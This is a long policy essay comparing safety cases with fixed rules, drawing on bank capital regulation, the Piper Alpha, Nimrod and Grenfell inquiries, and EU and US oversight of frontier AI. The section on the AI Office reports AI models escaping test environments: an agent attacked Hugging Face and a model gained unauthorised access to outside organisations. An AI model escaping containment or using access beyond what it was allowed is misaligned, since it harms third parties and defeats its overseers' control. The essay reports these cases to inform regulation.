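Basel II closely resembled a safety case, because banks supplied the most important inputs using a method that a supervisor had approved. It was not a purely goal-based duty, though, since regulators wrote the formula. It was also complicated. Behn and colleagues write that many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

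After the 2008 financial crisis, the committee brought back simple limits. Basel III, agreed in 2010, added a leverage ratio of 3%. In 2017 the committee added an "output floor", which stops a bank from using its own models to bring its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the total calculated with regulators' standard weights. Countries have introduced the floor on different timetables.

### One bank under three calculations

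Take a bank with assets of 1,000. Its models give an average risk weight of 20%, while the standard weights would give 50%.

| Calculation | Working | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own models | 1,000 × 20% × 8% | 16 |
| Output floor | 1,000 × 50% × 72.5% × 8% | 29 |
| Leverage ratio | 1,000 × 3% | 30 |

The bank has to satisfy all three, so it needs 30. With only 16, a fall of 1.6% in the value of its assets would have wiped out its shareholders. (Real requirements include extra buffers, and the leverage ratio counts only higher-quality capital.)

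The leverage ratio requires more than the models whenever the average modelled weight is below

3% / 8% = 37.5%

Below that point, the bank gains nothing from a model that gives it a lower average weight, since cutting the average from 20% to 10% would still leave it needing 30 of capital. Above that point, it still has a reason to understate its risks. A bank whose honest average is 50% needs 40 of capital, but only 30.4 if it can get the average down to 38%. A floor therefore limits how much a firm can gain from a persuasive assessment but does not ensure that the assessment is honest.

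### German banks and the loans they called safe

Behn and colleagues studied what happened when Germany introduced Basel II in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, only 45 applied to use their own models, but those 45 made about half the loans. Supervisors approved models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others still under standard weights. The bank reported a default probability for all these loans, but only the estimates for loans under its own models affected how much capital it had to hold.

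This allowed Behn and colleagues to compare the default probabilities that different banks reported for the same company in the same year. They found that the reported probability was 22 to 29% lower when it determined the bank's capital requirement. For the median loan, correcting the estimate would raise the requirement from 5.19 to between 5.85 and 6.09 per 100 lent.

They also compared the estimates with actual defaults between 2008 and 2012. The next table divides the model-based loans into four equal groups by reported risk. The capital figures are for lending without collateral.

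| Reported probability of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported risk | Capital required per 100 lent | Capital required if banks had used actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4 to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

Banks understated the probability of default most for the loans they called safest. A given understatement also lowers required capital most for these loans, because the regulators' formula is steepest at low probabilities. Across the sample, using actual default rates would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

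The gap lasted through Germany's recovery from the recession at the start of the period. The recession therefore doesn't seem to explain all of it, although a recession can make any model based on past data look too optimistic. The same banks' estimates for loans under standard weights were about right in the first year and slightly too high afterwards.

The banks charged average interest of 8.8% on the model-based loans and 7.9% on the others, which suggests they knew the model-based loans were riskier. The difference also appeared when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company. This evidence is weaker than the default figures, because the researchers had to infer interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

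The source of the bias is less clear. The approved models were slightly better than the others at ranking borrowers from safe to risky, but their risk estimates were too low across the whole ranking. Banks did not cut their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new system, and the error was larger for loans made after the reform than for loans made just before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that loan officers stopped entering unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a company's management. They do not allege fraud. A supervisor could therefore have been right to approve a model and still have received biased numbers from it.

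The results also bear on whether clear rules help small firms. Only the largest banks could afford the models, and they increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept using the standard weights. But among the banks with models, the larger ones understated default risk less, so size alone does not explain which banks understated it.

### Fifteen banks and the same American loans

In a syndicated loan, several banks lend jointly to one borrower. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used confidential data on 14,870 such loans from 2010 to 2013. They compared the risk estimates that fifteen large banks reported to American regulators with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. On average, one bank's default probabilities were 25% below the median, while another's were 69% above it.

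Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. A bank whose main capital ratio was one percentage point lower reported default probabilities about 0.07 percentage points lower. The difference in reported default probabilities between low- and high-capital banks could reach one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

Plosser and Santos tested several innocent explanations for why banks with less capital reported lower risk. Incompetent banks would make errors in both directions, without leaning towards low risk. Bolder banks might hold less capital and also worry less about borrowers, but the pattern persisted within individual banks over time. A choosy bank might join only the loans it considered safe, yet the pattern was even stronger among banks that had arranged the loan and so had other reasons to take part. The low-capital banks'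 estimates also explained the interest rates they charged less well, which suggests that the estimates left out information the banks used when setting rates.

The study has limits. The median of a few banks' estimates can be wrong, and some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their capital. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, finds that lenders' estimates also differ because lenders use different models and have different private information. Incentives therefore explain only part of the disagreement, and a low estimate is not always an attempt to save capital.

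Both studies found less bias where outsiders could check the banks' risk estimates. Plosser and Santos found a weaker link between a bank's capital and the risk it reported when the borrower was publicly traded, because more hard information is available about such companies. Behn and colleagues found that banks understated risk less for the few German companies that had a credit rating from an outside agency.

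### Which ratio predicted failure

A simple ratio may be harder to manipulate, but it also has to measure danger. Haldane and Madouros tested whether it does, using about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention. The risk-weighted capital ratios of the failed and surviving banks had not differed significantly before the crisis, but the failed banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average.

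The result reversed in a sample of about 8,500 insured American banks, most of them small, of which 442 failed. In this sample, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not do so reliably. Haldane and Madouros suggest that risk weights may work better for simple banks because their risks are easier to estimate. Another possibility they raise is that the leverage ratio may have lost its value as a warning because American banks already had to meet one and had responded by buying riskier assets.

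The second explanation would weaken the case for simple rules. Most large banks outside the United States did not have to meet a leverage ratio before the crisis, so they had little reason to manage theirs. A measure that predicts failure when banks have little reason to improve it may predict less well once it becomes a legal requirement. Haldane and Madouros acknowledge this and recommend giving the two ratios equal weight.

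They also tested how much data a complex measure needs. They built a model of bank failure from five indicators, including capital, earnings and liquidity, and fitted it to random samples of American banks. With samples of 100 banks, the model predicted other banks' failures worse than any single indicator, and with 1,000 it still did worse than liquidity alone. Aikman and colleagues (2021) also found that simple indicators often beat complex ones in predicting the failure of large banks. Their simulations suggest that this is more likely when data are scarce and extreme events are relatively common.

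Haldane and Madouros only partly support the case for bright-line rules. They wanted a shorter rulebook so that a smaller number of experienced supervisors could use more judgement. They also thought the 3% ratio was too low. They calculated that a ratio of about 4% would have best separated the banks that failed from those that survived, and that the largest banks would have needed more than 7% to guard against failure.

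### Why regulators keep both

Under Basel I, banks exploited fixed weights too. Behn and colleagues cite an argument by the economist Viral Acharya that low weights on mortgage-backed securities encouraged banks to buy them, and so helped make them a danger to the whole financial system. The banks did not have to mislead anyone to do this, because the rule itself set the low weights.

A leverage ratio has the same fault in a purer form. The bank in the example needs 30 of capital whether its average risk weight is 20% or 37.5%. It can swap government bonds for riskier, more profitable loans without raising new capital until the average reaches 37.5%. If the leverage ratio were the only rule, the bank could keep swapping past that point.

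Risk weights and the leverage ratio therefore make up for each other's weaknesses. The leverage ratio limits borrowing by a bank whose models rate all its assets as safe, while risk weights require more capital from a bank that holds many risky loans. Regulators have combined them in this way for some time. When Basel II began, a temporary floor kept requirements from falling below 80% of the Basel I level, and a 2010 American law made the standard weights a full floor for banks that use their own models.

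### The loosening in the United States

American regulators have lowered their own, stricter leverage ratio for the biggest banking groups. The OCC (2025) and two other agencies issued a rule in November 2025 that cut the requirement for the groups' main banking subsidiaries from 6% to between 3% and 4%. It took effect on 1 April 2026. Banking Dive reported that required capital would fall by an average of 28% at the subsidiaries, but by less than 2%, or about $13 billion, at the parent companies.

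The agencies wanted the leverage ratio to act as a backstop to the risk-weighted rules and to stop discouraging low-risk business such as trading in US government bonds, according to Orrick's *Prudential regulators finalize rule modifying enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards* (2025). It is fair to complain that the old rule was over-inclusive. Banks have bought more government bonds since the change, according to Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve official in charge of supervision, cited in Campbell's *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function* (2026). But Bowman championed the change, and the new rule has not yet been through a crisis.

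The risk-weighted rules are loosening as well. In March 2026 the same agencies replaced a 2023 proposal with a milder one, a change that the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) welcomes. According to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, the new version would lower large banks' requirements by about 5%, while the earlier one might have raised them by 20%. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that the Federal Reserve should finalise the new version by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

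Banks can thus also lower their capital requirements under a simple rule, by persuading regulators to change it. But the change has to be made in public, where anyone can see that 6% has become at most 4%, and a later government can reverse it. The reduction in Germany came about through thousands of separate estimates, and researchers needed access to confidential loan records to find it.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

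A developer that writes a safety case is in much the same position as a bank with an approved model. It knows more than the regulator, it produces the assessment, and it saves money if the assessment is favourable. German supervisors examined the method, but the evidence suggests that bias entered later, through the information that bank staff put into it. A regulator of AI could likewise approve a sound plan for testing dangerous capabilities and then receive results from testers who did not try very hard to bring them out.

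The comparison between banking and AI is weakest on data. In the German model-based sample, the supposedly safest quarter contained about 59,500 loan records. The banks' estimates implied about 36 defaults in that quarter, and there were about 315. Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case with a claimed chance of catastrophe of one in ten million per year, which no regulator could check against outcomes in this way. Even if the true chance were a thousand times higher, at one in ten thousand, eight developers with one such model each would together produce one catastrophe every 1,250 years on average.

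The lack of data makes a biased safety case harder to catch than a biased credit model, which strengthens the argument for a floor. It also makes the floor harder to set. Haldane and Madouros could work out after the crisis that 4% would have been a better ratio than 3%, but there are no past AI catastrophes to base a similar calculation on. AI also lacks a proven simple indicator. Training compute is the usual candidate, but its link to capability has weakened.

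Unlike a default probability, a safety case sets out its reasoning, so a reviewer can challenge an assumption without waiting for a disaster. Some of its smaller claims can also be tested against events. If a developer forecasts how far users will improve a model in the year after release, a regulator can check the forecast at the end of that year and keep a record of which developers' forecasts are consistently too low. The regulator could also have several outside teams assess the same model, much as several banks assess the same borrower, and ask for an explanation if the developer's estimate of the risk is the lowest.

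Bank capital also absorbs losses whatever their cause, including causes that the bank's risk models left out. AI has no such safeguard. The nearest equivalent would be a short list of measures that remain useful even if the safety case is wrong, such as two-person approval for copying the weights, outside testing before release and a deadline for reporting incidents. A developer could use its safety case to show that it needed nothing beyond the list, but it would still have to follow every item on it, however good its argument for an exemption. The list would sometimes burden the developer of a harmless model, as the leverage ratio burdens a bank that holds mostly government bonds, so it should contain only measures light enough to impose on every developer it covers.

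## Safety arguments and fixed rules in Piper Alpha, Nimrod and Grenfell Tower

Researchers could measure the bias in German banks' risk estimates because many borrowers defaulted, but engineering disasters are too rare for a similar measurement. Much of the evidence comes from public inquiries, which each explain one failure in depth but cannot show how many disasters a rule or a safety case prevented.

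Three British inquiries support different conclusions about safety arguments and fixed rules. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, the judge Lord Cullen recommended replacing detailed rules with safety cases. The Royal Air Force aircraft Nimrod XV230 already had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Before the 2017 fire that killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower in London, builders had fitted new cladding under a requirement that external walls "adequately" resist the spread of fire.

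### Piper Alpha and the offshore rulebook

Britain's detailed offshore rules were themselves a response to the sinking of the drilling rig Sea Gem in 1965, which killed 13 people. At the time, operators were instructed to follow an industry code, and the government could apparently penalise a company only by revoking its licence. An inquiry called for statutory rules with credible penalties, and Parliament passed an act in 1971.

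Officials then took until 1980 to finish the eleven sets of regulations, as Paterson (2011) recounts in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*. The first to deal with substantive health and safety questions appeared in 1976. The rules on controlling wells came last, after the North Sea's largest fields had begun production. The division of the Department of Energy that enforced the rules also issued the licences to drill, so it had a reason to keep oil production going.

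On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha started a spare pump without knowing that a relief valve was missing from its pipework. The cover in its place leaked, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded. The platform's permit-to-work forms were meant to show which equipment was out of service, but staff ran the system casually, and the previous shift had not passed on the information. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping into shared pipelines, which fed the fire.

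In a 2018 speech, Cullen recalled that consultants had warned the company's managers in 1986 that a prolonged high-pressure gas fire would be almost impossible to fight. The managers rejected undersea shut-off valves and fireproofing for the structure as impractical, without systematically assessing the hazard. Nine months before the disaster, a rigger had died after similar failures of permits and communication, and the investigation had not examined shift handovers.

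Cullen found that the rules suited individual pieces of equipment better than dangers that arise when components interact, and that they encouraged companies to aim at compliance instead of looking for the hazards on their own platform. But Cullen also described the government's inspections as "superficial to the point of being of little use". That criticism doesn't depend on whether the law contained rules or goals, because an inspector could have read a week's permits and watched a handover under either system.

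The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. It moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a regulator with no part in licensing, and in 1993 began requiring a safety case for every installation. The operator had to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, reduce the risks as far as reasonably practicable, and show that workers would have a temporary refuge and a way to escape. Supporters of the change argued in Parliament that minutely detailed rules would be impossible to write for such varied installations and would obstruct new technology (Hansard, 1991).

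The new system still kept some fixed rules. When ministers presented Cullen's report, they expected "some detailed prescriptive regulations" to remain necessary (Hansard, 1990). One such rule already existed in 1989, before Cullen had reported, when the Department of Energy made companies fit emergency valves to pipelines. Drafting the original rulebook had taken most of a decade, but officials could write a narrow rule quickly once they knew which fault to fix.

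### Offshore safety after 1993

The regulator's own *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (Health and Safety Executive, 1995) compared risks before and after planned improvements in 13 safety cases that had enough data. Expected deaths across the 13 installations fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%.

Three old platforms accounted for 82% of that reduction. The other ten installations together contributed only about half a death a year:

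2.81 × (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.5

These figures are also forecasts, not counts of deaths avoided. They came from safety cases that the operators prepared and needed the regulator to accept, so the operators had much the same incentive as a bank with an approved risk model. The HSE did not credit the regulations with all of the improvement, because companies had begun to change their platforms after the disaster, before the law required it.

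The regulator's response to the safety cases is more persuasive, because its staff evidently read them and asked for changes. By March 1995 they had sent companies 13 objections that had to be resolved before acceptance, and another 575 that might prevent it. Companies responded with new equipment, more rigorous risk assessment and better fire protection for escape routes.

Of the 1,102 workers who returned a questionnaire, 72% said compulsory safety cases made them more confident about how companies managed risk. Yet almost a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from the regulator, so some may have been reassured by a document they misunderstood. The regulations cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

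Paterson wrote in 2011 that no major disaster had yet tested the new system. This is weaker evidence of success than it sounds. Suppose a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha would have happened once every 24 years under the old approach, which is the time between Britain's first offshore petroleum act in 1964 and the explosion. The chance of a clear run from 1993 to 2011 would then be

e^(−18/24) ≈ 0.47

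even if safety cases had made no difference at all.

The HSE inspected about 100 installations in a programme that reported in 2007. It found that the main structures were reasonably sound but that pipes, valves and other equipment were deteriorating. Some companies could not keep track of which equipment was defective or overdue for maintenance. This was a failure of the central idea of the safety case, which an operator was supposed to revise as conditions changed.

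Paterson blames the way companies and the regulator put safety cases into practice, and argues that writing detailed rules for so complex an industry would be impossible. The sociologist Charles Woolfson was harsher in Times Higher Education, writing that oil companies dismissed any regulation with specific targets as old-fashioned and used the language of "modern goal-setting" to keep their discretion. Both can be right, since a complete rulebook may be impossible and an industry may still use that fact to resist a few feasible rules, such as a deadline for repairing a defective safety valve.

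### How the Nimrod safety case passed review

Nimrod XV230 had just refuelled in the air when leaking fuel, most probably an overflow from the refuelling, reached a hot-air duct and ignited. The crew could not reach the fire, and the compartment had no automatic system to put it out. Engineers had introduced the underlying flaws in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

A safety case was a chance to find them. Military regulations had required one since 2002, and work on the Nimrod's had begun in 2001. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of *The Nimrod Review* (2009) quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave wrote the official review, which traces the safety case from one organisation to the next.

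BAE Systems, the aerospace company responsible for the design, carried out the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the duct, was both "Open" and "Unclassified". At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting and signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft had given the project to a relatively junior person and did not read the reports carefully. It then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

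Haddon-Cave found that people generally assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. This closely matches Leveson's warning that people arguing that a system is safe stop looking for danger. But confirmation bias does not explain why someone signed a report without reading it, and no one needed engineering knowledge to see that 40% of the hazards were still open.

A bright-line rule could have helped in the Nimrod case without replacing the safety case. A rule that nobody may sign off a safety case while any hazard is open or unclassified would have stopped the 2004 handover, and a clerk could have enforced it by counting those hazards. It might not have saved the aircraft, because the ministry's team could still have closed H73 on paper by calling it tolerable, as it eventually did. Someone competent would still have had to question that judgement.

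### Why Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases

Despite this history, Haddon-Cave's review did not recommend abolishing safety cases. It concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) still called safety cases "invaluable" for analysing and anticipating risks.

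Haddon-Cave proposed changing who wrote military safety cases and what they were for. The documents had become long, obscure and expensive, and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Consultants wrote them, sometimes without ever having seen the aircraft. At RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, crews and engineers had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write short documents themselves, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", because the name "Safety Case" assumed that the aircraft was safe.

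Haddon-Cave did not favour more rules as an alternative. The ministry's safety rules were already extraordinarily complex, and Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, warned that complying with lengthy regulations also gives false comfort. This is a fair objection to a long rulebook, but it has less force against a single rule about open hazards.

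The ministry's logistics organisation was also trying to cut its output costs by 20% in five years while contractors prepared the safety case, and the review found that budgets had replaced airworthiness as the priority. Such cuts would also weaken enforcement of a fixed rule.

The review led to a new independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, whose experience suggests that poor safety cases are hard to eliminate. Its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* reports that audits still found safety cases poorly understood, and that all too often they collected evidence without an argument connecting it to the claim. The manual still uses the name "safety case".

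### How combustible cladding reached Grenfell Tower

Building law in England required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", given a building's height, use and position. A government guide, Approved Document B, described ways to meet this goal. Builders were free to meet it in other ways, but much of the industry treated the guide as if it were the law. For a tall building, they could show compliance with several kinds of evidence, drawn from the guide and the practice that grew up around it.

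| Evidence | What it was meant to show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surface rating, such as "Class 0" | Flames will not spread quickly over the outside | The tests could miss a combustible core |
| Limits on insulation above 18 metres | The insulation will contribute little to a fire | Builders could avoid them by relying on a full-scale test |
| Full-scale test | The complete wall resists a large fire | The result applies only to the wall tested |
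| Desktop assessment | An untested wall would pass the full-scale test | It rests on an expert's opinion |

The Class 0 fire rating was as precise as a bright-line rule should be, but it was based on a bad proxy for how a product would behave in a real fire. A product qualified if flames spread slowly enough across its surface and if its fire propagation index, a measure of the heat it gave off in a small furnace, was no higher than 12. Grenfell's new panels had two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The aluminium could shield the core in a small test, but not in a real fire that reached the panel's edges.

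The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, describes a large-scale fire test in 2001 in which panels of the type later used on the tower burned violently. The government did not publish the result or remove the Class 0 standard from its guidance. The Inquiry concluded that by 2016 the responsible department was well aware of the danger and had failed to act.

The guide was also ambiguous. Above 18 metres, it specified insulation and "filler material" of limited combustibility. After the fire, the government maintained that "filler" included the core of a panel, but many in the industry had not read it that way. The guidance on insulation was much clearer. Most of the boards at Grenfell were combustible foam, so the only recognised way to justify them was a full-scale test of the whole wall.

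The Inquiry found that manufacturers deceived their customers about such tests. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, passed a test in 2014 after adding fire-resistant boards to the wall, then did not mention the boards in its marketing. Kingspan, which made the rest, relied for years on a 2005 test of an earlier version of its product. Arconic, which made the panels, concealed results showing that they performed much worse when bent into the "cassette" shape that builders later used at Grenfell.

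Desktop assessments widened the problem. In a desktop assessment, a consultant reviewed tests of similar walls and gave an opinion on whether a new combination of materials would pass. Guidance from a building control trade body accepted this practice from 2014, although the consultant did not have to publish the reasoning. The assessment was in effect a small safety case, with few of the checks that a nuclear or offshore regulator would apply. The practice helped combustible materials get onto other towers, but the failure at Grenfell was more basic, since no one seems to have commissioned even an opinion on the finished wall.

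The architect, the main contractor and the cladding contractor at Grenfell Tower each assumed that checking the wall was someone else's job. The fire consultant, Exova, wrote in a draft that the refurbishment would not make external fire spread worse and promised to confirm this later, but never did. The council's building control department, which should have been the last safeguard, gave the project to an overstretched surveyor and certified the refurbishment in 2016.

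A proper test would have shown that the cladding on Grenfell Tower was unsafe. When the government tested similar walls in the summer of 2017, two with polyethylene-cored panels failed in under nine minutes, even though one of them had non-combustible insulation.

### The 2018 ban on combustible materials

The government's first response to Grenfell was an independent review by Judith Hackitt, a former chair of the HSE. In May 2018 she recommended clearer responsibilities and a system based on outcomes. She did not propose a ban on combustible cladding, but ministers introduced one, which took effect on 21 December 2018.

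The ban covers new building work on the external walls of residential buildings with a storey at least 18 metres above the ground. Apart from listed exceptions such as seals and window frames, every material in the wall must have a European fire rating of A1 or A2-s1,d0. Materials with these ratings contribute little or nothing to a fire, give off little smoke and produce no burning droplets.

This is much easier to check than whether a wall is adequate. An inspector lists the materials and looks up the rating of each one. A developer can no longer offer a desktop assessment or a full-scale test instead, so nobody has to decide how closely one wall resembles another.

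The ban also uses a better proxy than Class 0. For a panel to earn an A2 rating, each of its main components, including the core, must generally release no more than 3 megajoules of heat per kilogram when it burns completely. Polyethylene releases about 46, some 15 times the limit, and covering it with aluminium doesn't change that result because the core is tested separately.

The inspector still depends on an honest certificate and on the builder fitting the product the certificate describes. After the deception the Inquiry uncovered, neither is safe to assume. A regulator can deal with this by cutting a sample from the finished wall and sending it to a laboratory. Sampling would cost much less than rebuilding and burning a whole wall, and it gives a clear result.

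### The 18-metre line

The 18-metre height limit has drawn the most criticism. The figure was already in the guide, and people usually trace it to the reach of fire-service ladders. Inspectors measure up to the floor of the top storey. In a seven-storey building with 3-metre storeys, that floor is at 18 metres, so the ban applies. If each storey were 2 centimetres lower, the floor would be at 17.88 metres, and the ban would not cover a nearly identical building.

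In November 2019, fire spread rapidly over the cladding of the Cube, a student residence in Bolton just under 18 metres tall. Everyone escaped. The Cube was built before the ban, but the ban would not have covered a new building of the same height either.

The height threshold also ignores who lives in a building. A fit adult on the seventh floor may be able to leave faster than a care-home resident on the third. The Inquiry made this point about a related law, the Building Safety Act 2022, which defines "higher-risk" buildings partly as those at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall. It called a definition based on height alone essentially arbitrary and thought the presence of vulnerable people was more relevant.

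The ban is also over-inclusive. Architects complained that it made structural timber very difficult to use in the external walls of tall housing, whatever the rest of the design. In 2019 the High Court struck out the part that covered blinds and shutters because the government had not properly consulted their manufacturers.

The government fixed several of these faults without going back to the "adequately" standard. From December 2022, it extended the ban to hotels and hostels and prohibited metal panels with a polyethylene-type core on new work at any height. New guidance for residential buildings between 11 and 18 metres tall called for materials similar to those allowed under the ban, or a successful full-scale test. The 18-metre line now matters less because the prohibition on the most dangerous product applies at every height.

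### If the inspectors had stayed the same

We can separate bad law from bad checking by imagining a different law with the same inspectors. If Piper Alpha had needed a safety case in 1987, its operator would have had to write down the gas-fire hazard and explain why it had rejected the valves. The old rules did not require this, so that failure was due to the form of regulation. The neglected permits were a failure of checking, because the inspectors who overlooked them would probably have accepted a weak safety case as well.

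Nimrod was mostly a failure of checking, made worse by confirmation bias. Reviewers who do not read what they sign would be no better at enforcing a list of rules. But if someone had thought to require fire suppression wherever fuel and hot pipes share a compartment, and had applied that rule to old aircraft, any mechanic could have seen that the Nimrod did not comply.

At Grenfell, the form of regulation was more to blame. If the 2018 ban had been in force, even an overstretched surveyor could have looked up the panels and rejected them. The word "adequately" and the Class 0 standard gave that surveyor little help. But a bright-line rule gives little protection if its exceptions are poorly checked. The guide's limit on insulation was almost as clear as the ban, yet builders still installed combustible foam because a misleading test seemed to offer a lawful alternative and nobody examined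 it.

England has since put both approaches into law. The ban restricts what builders may put in a new wall, and the Building Safety Act requires those responsible for occupied high-rise homes to prepare a safety case report. This division is sensible because a polyethylene panel is dangerous on any tower, while the risk from a blocked stairwell or a faulty alarm depends on the building.

A regulator of frontier AI that accepted safety cases could set three fixed conditions based on these disasters. First, a developer could not release a model while its safety case listed any hazard as open or unclassified. Second, a named reviewer from outside the company would have to read the evidence and repeat at least one important test before signing. Third, the developer would have to hand over every result from its safety tests, so that it could not hide bad results as Celotex and Arconic did. Officials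 could check the first condition by counting the hazards listed as open or unclassified. Checking the other two would require an inspector with the time and ability to search the developer's test records.

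## Whether regulators can do the work: the EU AI Office and the FRONTIER Act

Few government inspectors could search a frontier developer's test records and understand what they found. A regulator without enough people who can do this will struggle both to write good rules and to assess safety cases, so the comparison between the two approaches depends on which tasks each requires and how often.

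### Four jobs that need different skills

| Job | Main skill | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a rule | Knowing which measures reduce the risk, and describing them precisely | Once |
| Checking a rule | Reading logs, counting events, testing a control | Every audit |
| Updating a rule | Noticing when a measure has stopped working or covers the wrong firms | Every year or two |
| Assessing a safety case | Finding a missing hazard or a weak step in an argument about a new model | Every release |

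Many security auditors can already do the second job. The first and fourth need people who understand frontier models. Writing a rule can be hard even in a familiar field. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a paper for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that four years later officials had still not settled which incidents count.

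In an invented example, ten specialists take six months to write a rule on the security of model weights. Updating the rule takes 20 person-months a year, and checking eight developers twice a year takes another 16, so three full-time people can do the work after the first year. If four specialists instead need two months to assess one safety case, and the eight developers release 24 models a year, assessing one safety case for each model takes 192 person-months a year, or 16 full-time specialists.

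This comparison makes the rule look better than it should, because the rule covers only security, while a safety case covers every serious danger. A regulator would need several teams to draft rules for all those dangers, though only temporarily.

### The AI Office's 40 safety staff

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

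The Office also has outside advisers. In *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the European Commission announced a Scientific Panel of 60 experts to advise on matters such as how to classify and evaluate models. According to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, most work in academia, and the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its Lead Scientific Adviser, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

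A panel like this is well suited to improving a rule, because its members can comment on a draft in a few days. It is less suited to assessing safety cases, because someone with a university job can't spend two months reading one company's evidence. The Commission has recognised that it needs more capacity for testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the EU would pay particular attention to cybersecurity and aim to have the extra capacity working by 2027. By then, the Office will have had its enforcement powers for at least several months.

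Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice give the Office their safety framework and, for each covered model, a report explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. The Office has to decide whether that reasoning is good enough. This is close to assessing a safety case, although developers do not need the Office's approval before releasing a model.

If each report took eight person-months, as in the example above, 40 people who did nothing else could assess 60 models a year. Projections from the Centre for the Governance of AI imply that roughly 20 to 78 new models a year will exceed the EU's compute threshold through 2028. The Office could keep up under the low projection but not the high one, and its staff also have to answer companies' questions, investigate incidents and revise guidance.

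### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and, where necessary, access to models. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. The first test of these powers concerns the summer's escapes, in which an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

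OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

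The companies may have a defence regardless of how good their safeguards were, because the AI Act exempts research and both escapes happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers internal research. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. But Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still apply to models a company never releases.

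This argument is about the scope of a law, so more engineers would not help the Commission win it. Legislators could have avoided it with a sentence stating that the exemption ends when a model enters a computer system outside the developer's control. If the Commission wins, it will need its technical staff to show that the companies' risk assessments were inadequate, and the companies know far more about their own test environments than the staff do.

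The EU's broad duty has one clear advantage over California's incident rule, which did not require OpenAI to report the attack. European law requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks in general, so the Commission has at least an arguable case against conduct that nobody described in advance.

### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would give much of this work to private firms. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and license "independent verification organizations". The bill would set developers' duties by tier, with each tier adding to the duties of the one below.

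| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
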